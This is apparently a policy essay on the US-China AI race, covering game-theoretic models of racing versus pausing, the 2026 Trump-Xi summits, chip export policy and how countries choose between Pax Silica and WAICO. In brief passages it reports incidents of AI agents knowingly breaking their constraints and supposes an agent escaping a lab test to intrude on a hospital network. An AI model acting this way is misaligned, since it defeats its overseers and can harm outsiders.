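*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks any treaty would be unstable because "breakout" is too easy and a state that fell only months behind might never catch up. The post replies that fear of losing does not turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that trusts its rival still has no reason to race. This is correct, but the fear raises the level of trust required. If being left behind is worth −10 in the earlier example instead of 0, a state must be 92 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, up from 67 per cent, before it will do the same.

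Aschenbrenner proposes instead that the United States build a lead and then use part of it to work on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that China would have to let this happen without attacking, and then accept American terms or succumb to American force. The plan also depends on Washington using its lead for safety, which the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing.

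The balance of power between the states matters as well. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a choice between pausing and racing in which racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They measure the cost of catastrophe against the value of a safe victory. The following results come from their formulas, for a contest where the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty:

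| Balance of power | Cost of catastrophe | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Below 1.6 | Both race |
| Equal | 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |
| Equal | Above 8.9 | Both pause |
| One side would win an even contest 88% of the time | 1.4 to 3.6 | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

The last row is a problem for Katzke and Futerman's argument, because trust does not help there. The laggard races even when it knows the leader has paused, since the pause is its best chance to catch up. A smaller advantage for the winner would make a joint pause easier. When the states are equal, cutting that advantage by 30 per cent lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to 0.8.

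Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because experts, voters and governments are taking the risk of losing control of AI more seriously. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. Much of their evidence about governments, such as the Bletchley Declaration and the first AI safety institutes, dates from 2023 and 2024. Later summits dropped the Bletchley warning, so governments' fears may not have grown as steadily as the public's. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only one decision, and that elections every four years can push a government away from its country's long-run interest.

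Fearon's objection is more fundamental, because he doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. To disarm a nuclear power, a state would have to find and destroy nearly all its weapons in an operation it could never test in advance. The defender could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities. If Fearon is right, states have much less reason to race. But Katzke and Futerman's argument for the trap is also much weaker, because it relies on the fear of such an advantage to make states prefer restraint. States would still compete commercially and militarily, but in more ordinary ways that allow retaliation, so Axelrod's reasoning would apply again.

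But leaders may not believe Fearon. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that a state could attack a rival because it wrongly expects that rival to gain the ability to disarm it.

Inspections are the last difficulty. Research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggests arms control works best when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, since it would need enormous, visible data centres. They admit better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this.

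Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so mixed. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. The proposal appeals to interests that firms already have, but it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

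### Atoms for Peace

Cooperation on a dangerous technology has outlived an alliance-building motive before. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissile material to an international agency for peaceful use. The programme, Atoms for Peace, was partly a Cold War campaign. It answered Soviet peace propaganda, reassured allies nervous about American nuclear weapons, and offered reactors and training to countries Washington wanted on its side. It also led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957 and still inspects nuclear sites.

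The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lasted partly because the Soviet Union, the United States' rival, belonged to it. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States had proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work, and the Soviet Union had refused. Atoms for Peace involved much less international control, and the Soviet Union became a founding member of the IAEA. The superpowers later found that they both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, gave the agency a much larger job by requiring members without nuclear weapons to accept its inspections. The treaty also promised those members access to peaceful nuclear technology, which gave them a reason to stay.

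Pax Silica and WAICO also offer technology to their members, but neither includes both great powers. AI is also harder to inspect than uranium, which inspectors can weigh and seal. The treaty that gave the International Atomic Energy Agency most of its inspection duties came 13 years after the agency opened, which is a long time given how fast AI develops.

The programme also did harm. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Governments that offer advanced AI to attract partners could likewise spread capabilities they later regret sharing. The IAEA is also a favourable example, because people are more likely to remember institutions that survived than those that failed.

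### Whether only a crisis will do

Chatham House doubts that governments will build strong AI institutions in advance. It suggests that a durable system may emerge only in a crisis, "when the political costs of inaction clearly exceed the costs of coordination".

Weak regulators, as well as the rivalry between the United States and China, may prevent enlightened self-interest from sustaining cooperation. Industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion, while the EU allocated €1 billion to implementing and enforcing its AI Act. Regulators depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. Governments also increasingly disagree about what counts as credible evidence, so they may not recognise a danger at the same time.

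A crisis could help by making mutual cheating look worse. If P, the payoff for mutual cheating in Axelrod's game, fell from 1 to −3, the threshold for cooperation would drop from 0.5 to 0.25. The history of nuclear weapons offers some support. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the superpowers had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 suggests that institutions built before a crisis also matter for cooperation. By that September, governments had adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping affected countries. They moved quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and had published guidelines on the subject the year before. The agency itself was founded without a comparable accident, so durable institutions can form without a crisis.

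A crisis could also drive states away from cooperation if, for example, a frightening accident convinced a government that its rival was close to a decisive lead. If P fell to −3 but T rose to 15, the threshold would be 12/18, or 0.67, higher than before the crisis. The effect would depend largely on whether each side blamed the technology or the other country.

Smaller incidents have had little visible effect on cooperation so far. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites reports on incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them. Trump and Xi agreed on a safety channel that September, but the timing alone does not show that the incidents caused it, and a channel for talking falls far short of inspections. Waiting for a worse incident to prompt cooperation is risky, because if an AI system permanently escaped human control,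 governments would have no later chance to cooperate.

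## How leaders' short-term interests start and stop cooperation

Leaders face elections, budgets and lobbies long before cooperation brings any long-run gain. These pressures can push them into an AI agreement as easily as out of one. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and reportedly reached some agreement on AI each time, while their governments continued their dispute over chips.

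### The two-level game

*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, describes how foreign and domestic bargaining affect each other. A leader negotiates simultaneously with foreign governments and with the people at home whose support the leader needs, such as legislators, ministries, companies and voters. Putnam called the agreements that would win approval at home a country's win-set. Two governments can make a deal only where their win-sets overlap.

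Leaders depend on other people's support even when an agreement doesn't require a vote. An American treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but a president can announce an understanding with Xi without one. He still needs officials to carry it out, and he would rather not anger the industries that back him. Xi faces no competitive elections, but he too depends on ministries, security agencies and the armed forces to implement what he promises.

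Putnam's main example was the Bonn economic summit of 1978. Jimmy Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to the world level, while West Germany and Japan promised measures to stimulate their economies. In each government, some officials already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but they were too weak to get it adopted. The international bargain gave them the support they needed.

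A leader can also win approval by adding an unrelated benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president will go ahead with an AI safety channel only if total support at home is above zero:

| Group | Channel alone | Channel plus Chinese farm purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Security officials | −3 | −3 |
| AI companies | +1 | +1 |
| Farm states | 0 | +4 |
| Total | −2 | +2 |

China's crop purchases save the channel, although they don't make anyone safer from AI. If China stopped buying the crops, the channel would lose its support even though the danger it was meant to address had not changed.

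Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, in which a leader wants to keep the promise but can't get it approved at home. The threat of retaliation can deter voluntary defection, but it can't supply the votes a leader needs for approval.

Leaders get much of the credit for an agreement on the day they announce it, while carrying it out is slow, technical work that few voters notice. Leaders with short time horizons already find it harder to keep promises in a repeated game, and the early credit gives them more reason to start cooperation than to finish it.

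### Geneva and Lima, 2024

At a summit in California in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. They also restored military contacts and promised to work together against fentanyl. Officials met in Geneva the following May. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026).

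In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As late as June 2026, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The agreement required little of either government. Neither gave up chips or weapons or accepted inspectors, and neither was known to be planning to let AI make that decision. Biden's party had just lost the presidential election, so he had two months left in office and could not bind his successor.

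The Geneva channel lapsed when Trump took office. The Lima statement was easier to maintain because it required no staff, but the two leaders announced no way to verify compliance with it.

### Beijing, May 2026

When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start talks between their governments on AI. China announced this as a formal result of the summit, but the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), did not mention AI. It listed an initial order for 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases through 2028, renewed access for American beef, and a Chinese promise to address shortages of rare earths. It described two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, as the "cornerstone" of the agreement.

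Trump's party faced midterm elections that November, and aircraft orders are easier to explain to voters than a dialogue about AI. China had reason to publicise the talks because they made it look equal to the United States in advanced technology.

Four months later, nobody had signed anything on AI, and Chinese buyers were still not receiving the Nvidia chips that Washington had licensed, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). The promised dialogue then took place. A few days before Xi's visit to Washington, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and discussed both trade and AI with him, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

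### Washington, September 2026

The summit in Washington produced the most concrete result of the year. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes these terms from the White House's fact sheet. The leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, but China's foreign ministry kept calling the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

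The trade terms were more precise. The two sides backed lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. Trump also urged Xi to refine more oil, at a time when energy prices were high and the midterms were less than six weeks away. Xi wanted looser chip controls, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), but the controls became tighter in November.

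Earlier in the week of the summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed to He that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Putnam's theory helps explain why Trump's public position was almost the opposite of what Bessent was negotiating. A notification channel does not restrict what American companies may build, so Trump could approve it and still tell opponents of regulation that he had conceded nothing.

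Industry pressure was mixed. The day before the summit, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for shared rules and fast reporting of incidents. Roytburg notes that other American technology leaders did not necessarily support them, and that the testing standards the two companies want would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet. OpenAI and Anthropic may well be sincere about the danger, but the rules would also benefit them commercially.

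By 17 November the governments had still not said who would staff the channel, what kind of incident would count, or what the other side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an AI agent escaped from a test in an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States. Without agreed criteria, they might mistake an accident for an attack.

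### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The phrase is hard to interpret because the article does not explain what the guardrails are and other accounts of the meeting do not use it. Trump also said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition.

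The evidence for an understanding on military AI is better, but it comes from one side. Bessent described it inconsistently on American television the next day. According to AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. If a general ordered an offensive and drones then chose their own targets, that would be consistent with the last version but not the first.

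China's account is even vaguer. In the state news agency Xinhua's version, carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence. That version contains nothing about guardrails or military decisions. No joint text on either point is public, so outsiders have only what officials and leaders chose to tell reporters.

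At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). His position does not strictly contradict a private understanding with Xi, which binds no American company and gives no international body any authority, but it limits what "guardrails" could mean in practice. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent insisted that this competition would not affect the military understanding.

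The leaders settled little else. Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers", weeks after Republicans lost ground in the farm states. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that a farm deal could help Trump at home and was easier to advance than anything on AI or chips. Xi also gained, by showing that he could keep Washington engaged while hosting a major regional summit. BigGo Finance reported that the two sides had agreed to maintain their trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. However, AsiaOne's later report suggests that they left both the truce and the tariff cuts for a fourth meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

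### The British technology deal

Domestic bargains can also interrupt cooperation between allies. During Trump's state visit to Britain in September 2025, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. By December the United States had reportedly suspended it because it wanted trade concessions. The reported disputes included British food standards and the digital services tax, which falls mainly on large American technology companies.

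Nobody was complaining that the AI cooperation had gone badly. Trump had already had the ceremony, and American farmers and technology companies stood to gain more from British trade concessions than from joint research. The British government would have angered farmers and consumers by giving way on food.

Putnam thought that a small win-set could help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that voters at home would never accept more. Britain was in this position on food, but Washington responded by withholding something else Britain wanted, despite their long alliance. A president can add farm purchases to an AI agreement to get it approved, or suspend an AI agreement to get farm concessions.

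### Chips for a share of the revenue

The Trump administration has changed its mind several times about selling AI chips to China:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, which halts sales |
| July–August 2025 | Allows the sales again; Nvidia and its rival AMD agree to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue |
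| December 2025 | Says it will allow the more powerful H200, for 25 per cent |
| January 2026 | Begins to judge some applications case by case instead of presuming refusal |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries' data centres |

The revenue share is hard to defend as a security policy, because a chip that would help China's armed forces is just as dangerous when the US government takes a quarter of the price. It makes more sense as a domestic bargain in which Nvidia gets customers, the government gets money, and Trump gets something to offer Xi. A president could honestly believe that selling older chips is safe and keeps China dependent on American technology, but he could act on that belief without taking a share of the revenue.

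Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* treats the sales as part of a broader softening and argues that Trump has no interest in organising allies to contain China. That is hard to reconcile with Pax Silica, the coalition his State Department runs. The president and his officials could want different things. If so, a foreign government that joins the coalition can't be sure whether it reflects the president's policy or only his officials'.

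Chinese politics also hindered the bargain. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips. Xi may have wanted better chips than the H200, or an end to the controls in principle. Either way, the sale suited Nvidia and Trump but not a Chinese government that wants to stop relying on American suppliers.

The Commerce Department had reason to issue the November rule because Chinese companies were getting around the old one.

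### Who could run the talks

Asia Society accepts that mistrust and rivalry help explain the thin results, but argues that even willing leaders would struggle because neither government has an institution fit to run talks on advanced AI. Such an institution would need to evaluate models, judge threats to national security, understand the effects on industry, conduct diplomacy and reach the top leadership. In both countries, these abilities are split among different institutions.

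In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most expertise in testing the strongest models. It can't license or block models, and companies give it access to them voluntarily. The intelligence agencies have more authority but aren't set up for such testing. The Treasury leads the talks with China because they grew out of trade negotiations, though it doesn't usually handle AI and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's staff is small.

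China's internet regulator controls online content and data, its industry ministry sets technical standards, and its foreign ministry represents the country abroad but cannot direct the other two. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is a network of institutes that does not itself test models. A Chinese negotiator might therefore promise something that the security services or the army would not carry out, which Putnam calls involuntary defection.

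This explains better than short-term interest why the Geneva talks produced no results, since generalist diplomats ran the talks and neither side sent people with authority over the models. It is less convincing as an alternative to short-term interest in 2026, because political choices helped create the weakness. In April, the White House forced out CAISI's new head four days into the job over previous work at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order.

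The trade talks are a useful comparison because the same leaders launched them at the same summits. Trump and Xi chartered the Board of Trade in May. By mid-November it had held its first meeting and was about to convene a working group on farming, though it has not finished its tariff cuts. The AI channel still had no publicly named staff. Leaders seem able to set up institutions quickly when they want the result. But trade ministries also have decades of practice and a shared vocabulary of tariffs and quotas, which AI officials lack, so the comparison supports Asia Society's view as well.

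### Whether small bargains grow

A more hopeful view is that lasting channels usually begin as short-term bargains, and that the motive for starting one matters less than how officials use it later. Analysts told CBS News after the Washington summit that its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, even without a breakthrough. Chen similarly argued for starting with farm trade, because an easy success could build trust for harder subjects. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the May summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework.

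Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, was more doubtful in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She said both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. She and the hopeful analysts could both be right, since it is much easier for a government to agree to a channel for warnings than to a limit on what it may build.

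Asia Society thinks the misuse of AI in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons could be the easiest subject for technical exchange between the US and China, because neither government wants terrorists or other states to gain such abilities. China's official framework on AI safety lists this risk, and the US Department of Energy has tested models for nuclear risks since 2024. Asia Society expects cybersecurity to be much more sensitive, given American accusations of Chinese hacking. Even on the easier subjects, it expects the process to take at least one to two years.

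The hotline between Washington and Moscow is the best precedent for the hopeful view. The two governments agreed to set it up in 1963 and kept it for decades, through many changes of leader and several crises. But their agreement was written, with an annex describing the equipment and the cable route. The precedents between Washington and Beijing are less encouraging. China suspended several military dialogues in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Both times the means of communication existed, and Beijing showed its anger by refusing to use them.

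Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that such a channel would need speed, technical expertise, agreed protocols and resilience. Resilience is the hardest to get from a political bargain, because a leader who values the channel mainly as a concession will be tempted to withdraw it when relations worsen.

### Durability so far

Several of these measures did not last. The Geneva channel ended after a change of president. The United States reportedly suspended the British deal after about three months, with the same president in office. Trump reversed the H20 ban after about the same length of time.

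The September channel has held up slightly better. Since Trump and Xi agreed to it, Trump's party has lost Congress and Washington has tightened its chip controls, yet the two leaders still met and neither has renounced the agreement. This is modest evidence of durability, because the leaders also had tariffs, energy and crops to discuss and might have met without any interest in AI. Nobody outside the two governments knows whether an official would answer an alert today.

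The next risk comes from trade. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the unfinished tariff deal, the chip curbs and the changed politics in Washington among the things that could test the détente. Bessent and He handle both AI and tariffs, so if the truce collapses in January, either could suspend the AI talks to gain leverage over trade, as the United States reportedly did to Britain. The two governments could reduce this risk by giving the incident channel to officials who don't negotiate tariffs.

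## Why other states join one side, both or neither

Other governments have to choose partners without knowing whether the truce between Washington and Beijing will last. A country with ties to both powers may have to cut ties with one if the truce collapses. But if it holds, a country that gave up Chinese technology to please Washington may see American companies return to the Chinese market.

### Balancing, joining for profit and hedging

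In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that states ally against whichever power threatens them most, which is not always the strongest. He judged a threat by a state's total power, its distance, its ability to attack and how aggressive its intentions seemed. He found that governments in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 usually joined forces against a threat, which he called balancing. They seldom gave in and sided with it, and those that did tended to be weak states with no useful allies. If Walt is right, a country that fears China should join Pax Silica even if WAICO offers it more.

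Randall Schweller objected in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that Walt had considered only states under threat. Other states join the stronger side because they expect to share its gains, as Italy did in June 1940, when it entered the war beside Germany with France almost beaten. A government that chose an AI coalition this way would join whichever one offered the best chips, loans or training, and might leave when the offers changed.

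A third choice is hedging, or keeping ties with rival powers to avoid depending on either. Hedging has drawbacks. The country may have to maintain two sets of equipment, and each power may withhold its best technology from a partner it doesn't fully trust. These drawbacks help distinguish hedging from joining for profit, since a state that accepts two free offers isn't necessarily protecting itself against anything.

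### Abandonment and entrapment

A state that picks one side still has to decide how closely to tie itself to its partner. Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes two dangers in this choice. An ally may fail to help when needed (abandonment), or may drag its partner into a quarrel the partner doesn't share (entrapment). Promising an ally more support makes abandonment less likely but entrapment more likely, because an ally that is sure of support can take more risks.

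Neither AI coalition promises to defend its members, but they still risk abandonment and entrapment, as military allies do. Britain experienced something like abandonment when the United States reportedly suspended their technology agreement. The Netherlands has more reason to fear entrapment, because closer cooperation with Washington could bring requests for ASML to give up more of its sales to China.

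The dilemma is worse for states that have little to offer. Washington can replace a small customer more easily than the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, so the customer has to show more loyalty to get the same attention.

### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), but it doesn't make the advanced chips its AI plans require. Oil brings in about half of its export earnings. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev wants AI to improve how the state and the economy run and to become an export industry. He created a presidential council on AI in May 2025 and announced an AI ministry that autumn.

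Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026. The country had a good deal to offer. It supplied 28 per cent of the uranium that American civilian reactors received in 2025, second only to Canada. It also processes beryllium, tantalum and niobium, and a mining group there plans to produce 15 tonnes of gallium a year.

American companies supply much of what Kazakhstan wants in return. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips. In June the ministry and the state telecoms company signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer, for a site in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. The minister says the planned site will hold 100,000 GPUs and cost $10 billion. Construction has begun, and he hopes to open the first 186 megawatts in 2027.

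Kazakhstan was buying American chips before Pax Silica existed, so it did not have to join to get them. It may have joined to make its access more secure. RUSI reports that the first supercomputer was late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. Alimzhanov (2026), in *Kazakhstan’s Pax Silica Accession Bodes Well for Foreign Investment*, thought joining would also reassure investors.

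Three weeks later, on 16 July, Kazakhstan helped found WAICO. China's contribution to the country's AI is harder to trace, but the Chinese company 01.AI was a partner in one of Kazakhstan's national language models, AlemLLM. Beijing also offered prestige. At the Shanghai conference, Tokayev stood at Xi's right for the group photograph and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN secretary-general. He said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI, according to Xinhua, and offered to host its first meeting in Astana.

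A seat in WAICO could also have practical value. China's foreign ministry said it wanted to coordinate technical standards and governance rules with other countries, Haidar reported in *Experts* (The Astana Times, 2026). A country that buys most of its technology abroad will have to accept such standards whether or not it helps write them.

Washington reacted with the draft letter that warned partners against joining both coalitions. According to the opinion article *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026), officials had still not sent it by 9 November. Kazakhstan was not among the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration later that month. But apart from Qatar, only two of the eighteen or so countries that joined Pax Silica after its launch signed the declaration, so Kazakhstan's absence was hardly a punishment. On 2 October,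 seven weeks after Reuters described the letter, Firebird and its Kazakh partners still signed an initial agreement to build a data centre.

Kazakhstan has not commented publicly on the letter and keeps working with both powers. Alekeyev thinks it offers the United States a place to promote voluntary safety rules and offers China its presence in a new institution. On 6 November, Tokayev and King Abdullah II of Jordan hosted a meeting on AI security for Central Asian leaders, which let Kazakhstan set its own agenda.

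Hedging describes Kazakhstan's two memberships better than balancing does. The country borders both China and Russia and has a defence treaty with Russia, so it could hardly join a coalition against either. Profit explains part of its conduct, since both memberships have had few drawbacks so far. But Kazakhstan also has two flagship language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, built on weights from the American company Meta, alongside the one developed with the Chinese company 01.AI. Paying for overlapping models makes more sense for a country that wants a backup than for one that seeks only profit, although separate teams may simply have chosen different partners.

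Kazakhstan's hedge between the United States and China is weakest in hardware. If Washington refused licences for the Ekibastuz chips, Kazakhstan would have no equivalent Chinese supply ready. Withholding uranium in response would also hurt Kazakhstan, which needs the export income.

### India moves closer without leaving BRICS

India has stronger reasons than Kazakhstan to balance against China. At least 20 Indians died when Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their disputed border in 2020, and India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps soon afterwards. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, during the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi.

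By November, India was in the inner group. The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) quotes the State Department's account of the San Francisco Declaration, in which India and nine other governments accepted that economic security is fundamental to national security. India's status had risen since January 2025, when it was not among the 18 close partners to which the Biden administration offered unlimited chips.

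The material gains are less clear. The declaration gives India no investment, manufacturing contract or automatic access to controlled technology, as the newsletter Makhana Mornings points out in *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026). The declaration also doesn't ban any supplier. This is some evidence that India joined partly out of concern about China, since a government interested only in profit might have waited for better terms.

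India has nevertheless stayed in BRICS, although it did not join China, Russia and at least four other members in helping to found WAICO. BRICS membership gives India influence among developing countries while it balances against China in technology supply. Unlike Kazakhstan, India can do this without belonging to both AI bodies, because Washington has not made leaving BRICS a condition of Pax Silica membership.

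### The European Union keeps its own law

The EU attended the launch of Pax Silica but declined to sign. According to Yurieva's *Who moves next in the global AI race?*, it joined in June 2026 after settling internal disagreements with France. Shortly before, US secretary of state Marco Rubio had argued in Senate testimony that American leadership in AI "is not permanent", an unusually frank reason to recruit partners.

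The EU signed the Pax Silica Declaration without having to give up its AI Act, the binding law that American officials dislike. It joined talks about chips and minerals while making almost no legal concessions, and the United States gained one of the world's largest markets as a signatory. The two sides could still clash later, because one of the working groups proposed in San Francisco would deal with policies that favour innovation, which they define differently.

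The EU is hedging mainly against the United States. Its members rely on American cloud services and models, and many also rely on American troops, so they would be badly hurt if the United States abandoned them. The EU has therefore joined the American coalition while trying to build alternatives to American technology. Yurieva expects this "managed duality" to continue, but doesn't know how the coalition's other members will react.

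Investing in AI at home may not make Europe less dependent on other countries. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion, yet foreign companies own much of the infrastructure being built in Europe. European private equity and venture capital firms invested $6.8 billion in European AI companies in 2025 and $6.21 billion in American ones. Data centres in Europe reduce dependence only if Europeans could keep running them after a dispute with the owners.

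### Ethiopia has little to lose

A poor country may not be able to choose between the two coalitions. Ethiopia helped found WAICO, and no African state belongs to Pax Silica. About half of Ethiopians have electricity at home, and the country has no chip industry or advanced AI laboratory to bargain with.

Ethiopia's innovation ministry said that membership reflected a "growing commitment to artificial intelligence, digital transformation and international technology cooperation", according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The ministry named no model, data centre or funding that Ethiopia would receive. This makes the decision look less like a trade for specific benefits than a way to gain access, without giving anything up, to whatever China may offer later.

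Joining was also respectable because the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and told the Shanghai conference that every nation needed "a seat at the table". A minister could therefore present WAICO membership at home as support for the UN's aims, without mentioning the rivalry with Washington.

The American alternative has been unreliable for Ethiopia. In January 2022 the United States ended the country's duty-free access under its African trade programme because of human rights abuses in the Tigray war. The abuses were a serious reason, but an Ethiopian official could still conclude that a supplier with fewer political conditions is safer. This does not prove that Ethiopia has taken China's side. An American offer of affordable computing would be a better test, because Ethiopia could then choose between the two countries.

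### How far the world has split

The membership lists suggest that countries are sorting themselves, or that the great powers are sorting them. The longest list of Pax Silica members has 27 names, counting the Netherlands, whose status is unclear, and the EU, which is not a state. That leaves 26 states. WAICO had 38 members in August. If belonging to one had no connection with belonging to the other, the expected number of states in both would be:

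(26 × 38) / 193 ≈ 5.1

Reports have found only one country, Kazakhstan, that has joined both sides. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* counted one such country in September, and RUSI and Alekeyev still counted one in October and November. If both lists of members were drawn at random, an overlap of one or none would occur about 2 per cent of the time, so chance is a poor explanation.

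The United States and China recruited different kinds of country, so their groups would share few members even if neither objected to double membership. Washington looked for chipmakers, investors and mineral producers, while China appealed to developing countries. The WAICO founders included 10 African and 12 Asian states, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The small overlap therefore doesn't show that states are choosing sides out of loyalty or fear.

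The draft letter can't explain most of the split either. All of Pax Silica's known signatories and WAICO's 29 founders had joined before Reuters reported on the letter in mid-August. American diplomats may have privately discouraged partners before then, but there is no public evidence of how many they approached.

Southeast Asia gives a closer comparison, because its governments share a region and a tradition of avoiding blocs. Two of ASEAN's 11 members, Singapore and the Philippines, belong to Pax Silica. Five others, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar, signed the WAICO agreement at its founding, according to 商傳媒's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026). No member was in both. If two members had been picked at random for Pax Silica and five for WAICO, there would be no overlap about 27 per cent of the time, so the region offers little evidence of a divide.

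China has invited Singapore to join WAICO, and the Singaporean government said in September that it would consider the invitation alongside its wider relations with China and others, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). Teo, the digital development minister, worries that incompatible standards would make business harder for Singaporean companies. Analysts told 商傳媒 that joining could give Singapore a say in those standards and reduce its dependence on the United States, but might also provoke American technology sanctions.

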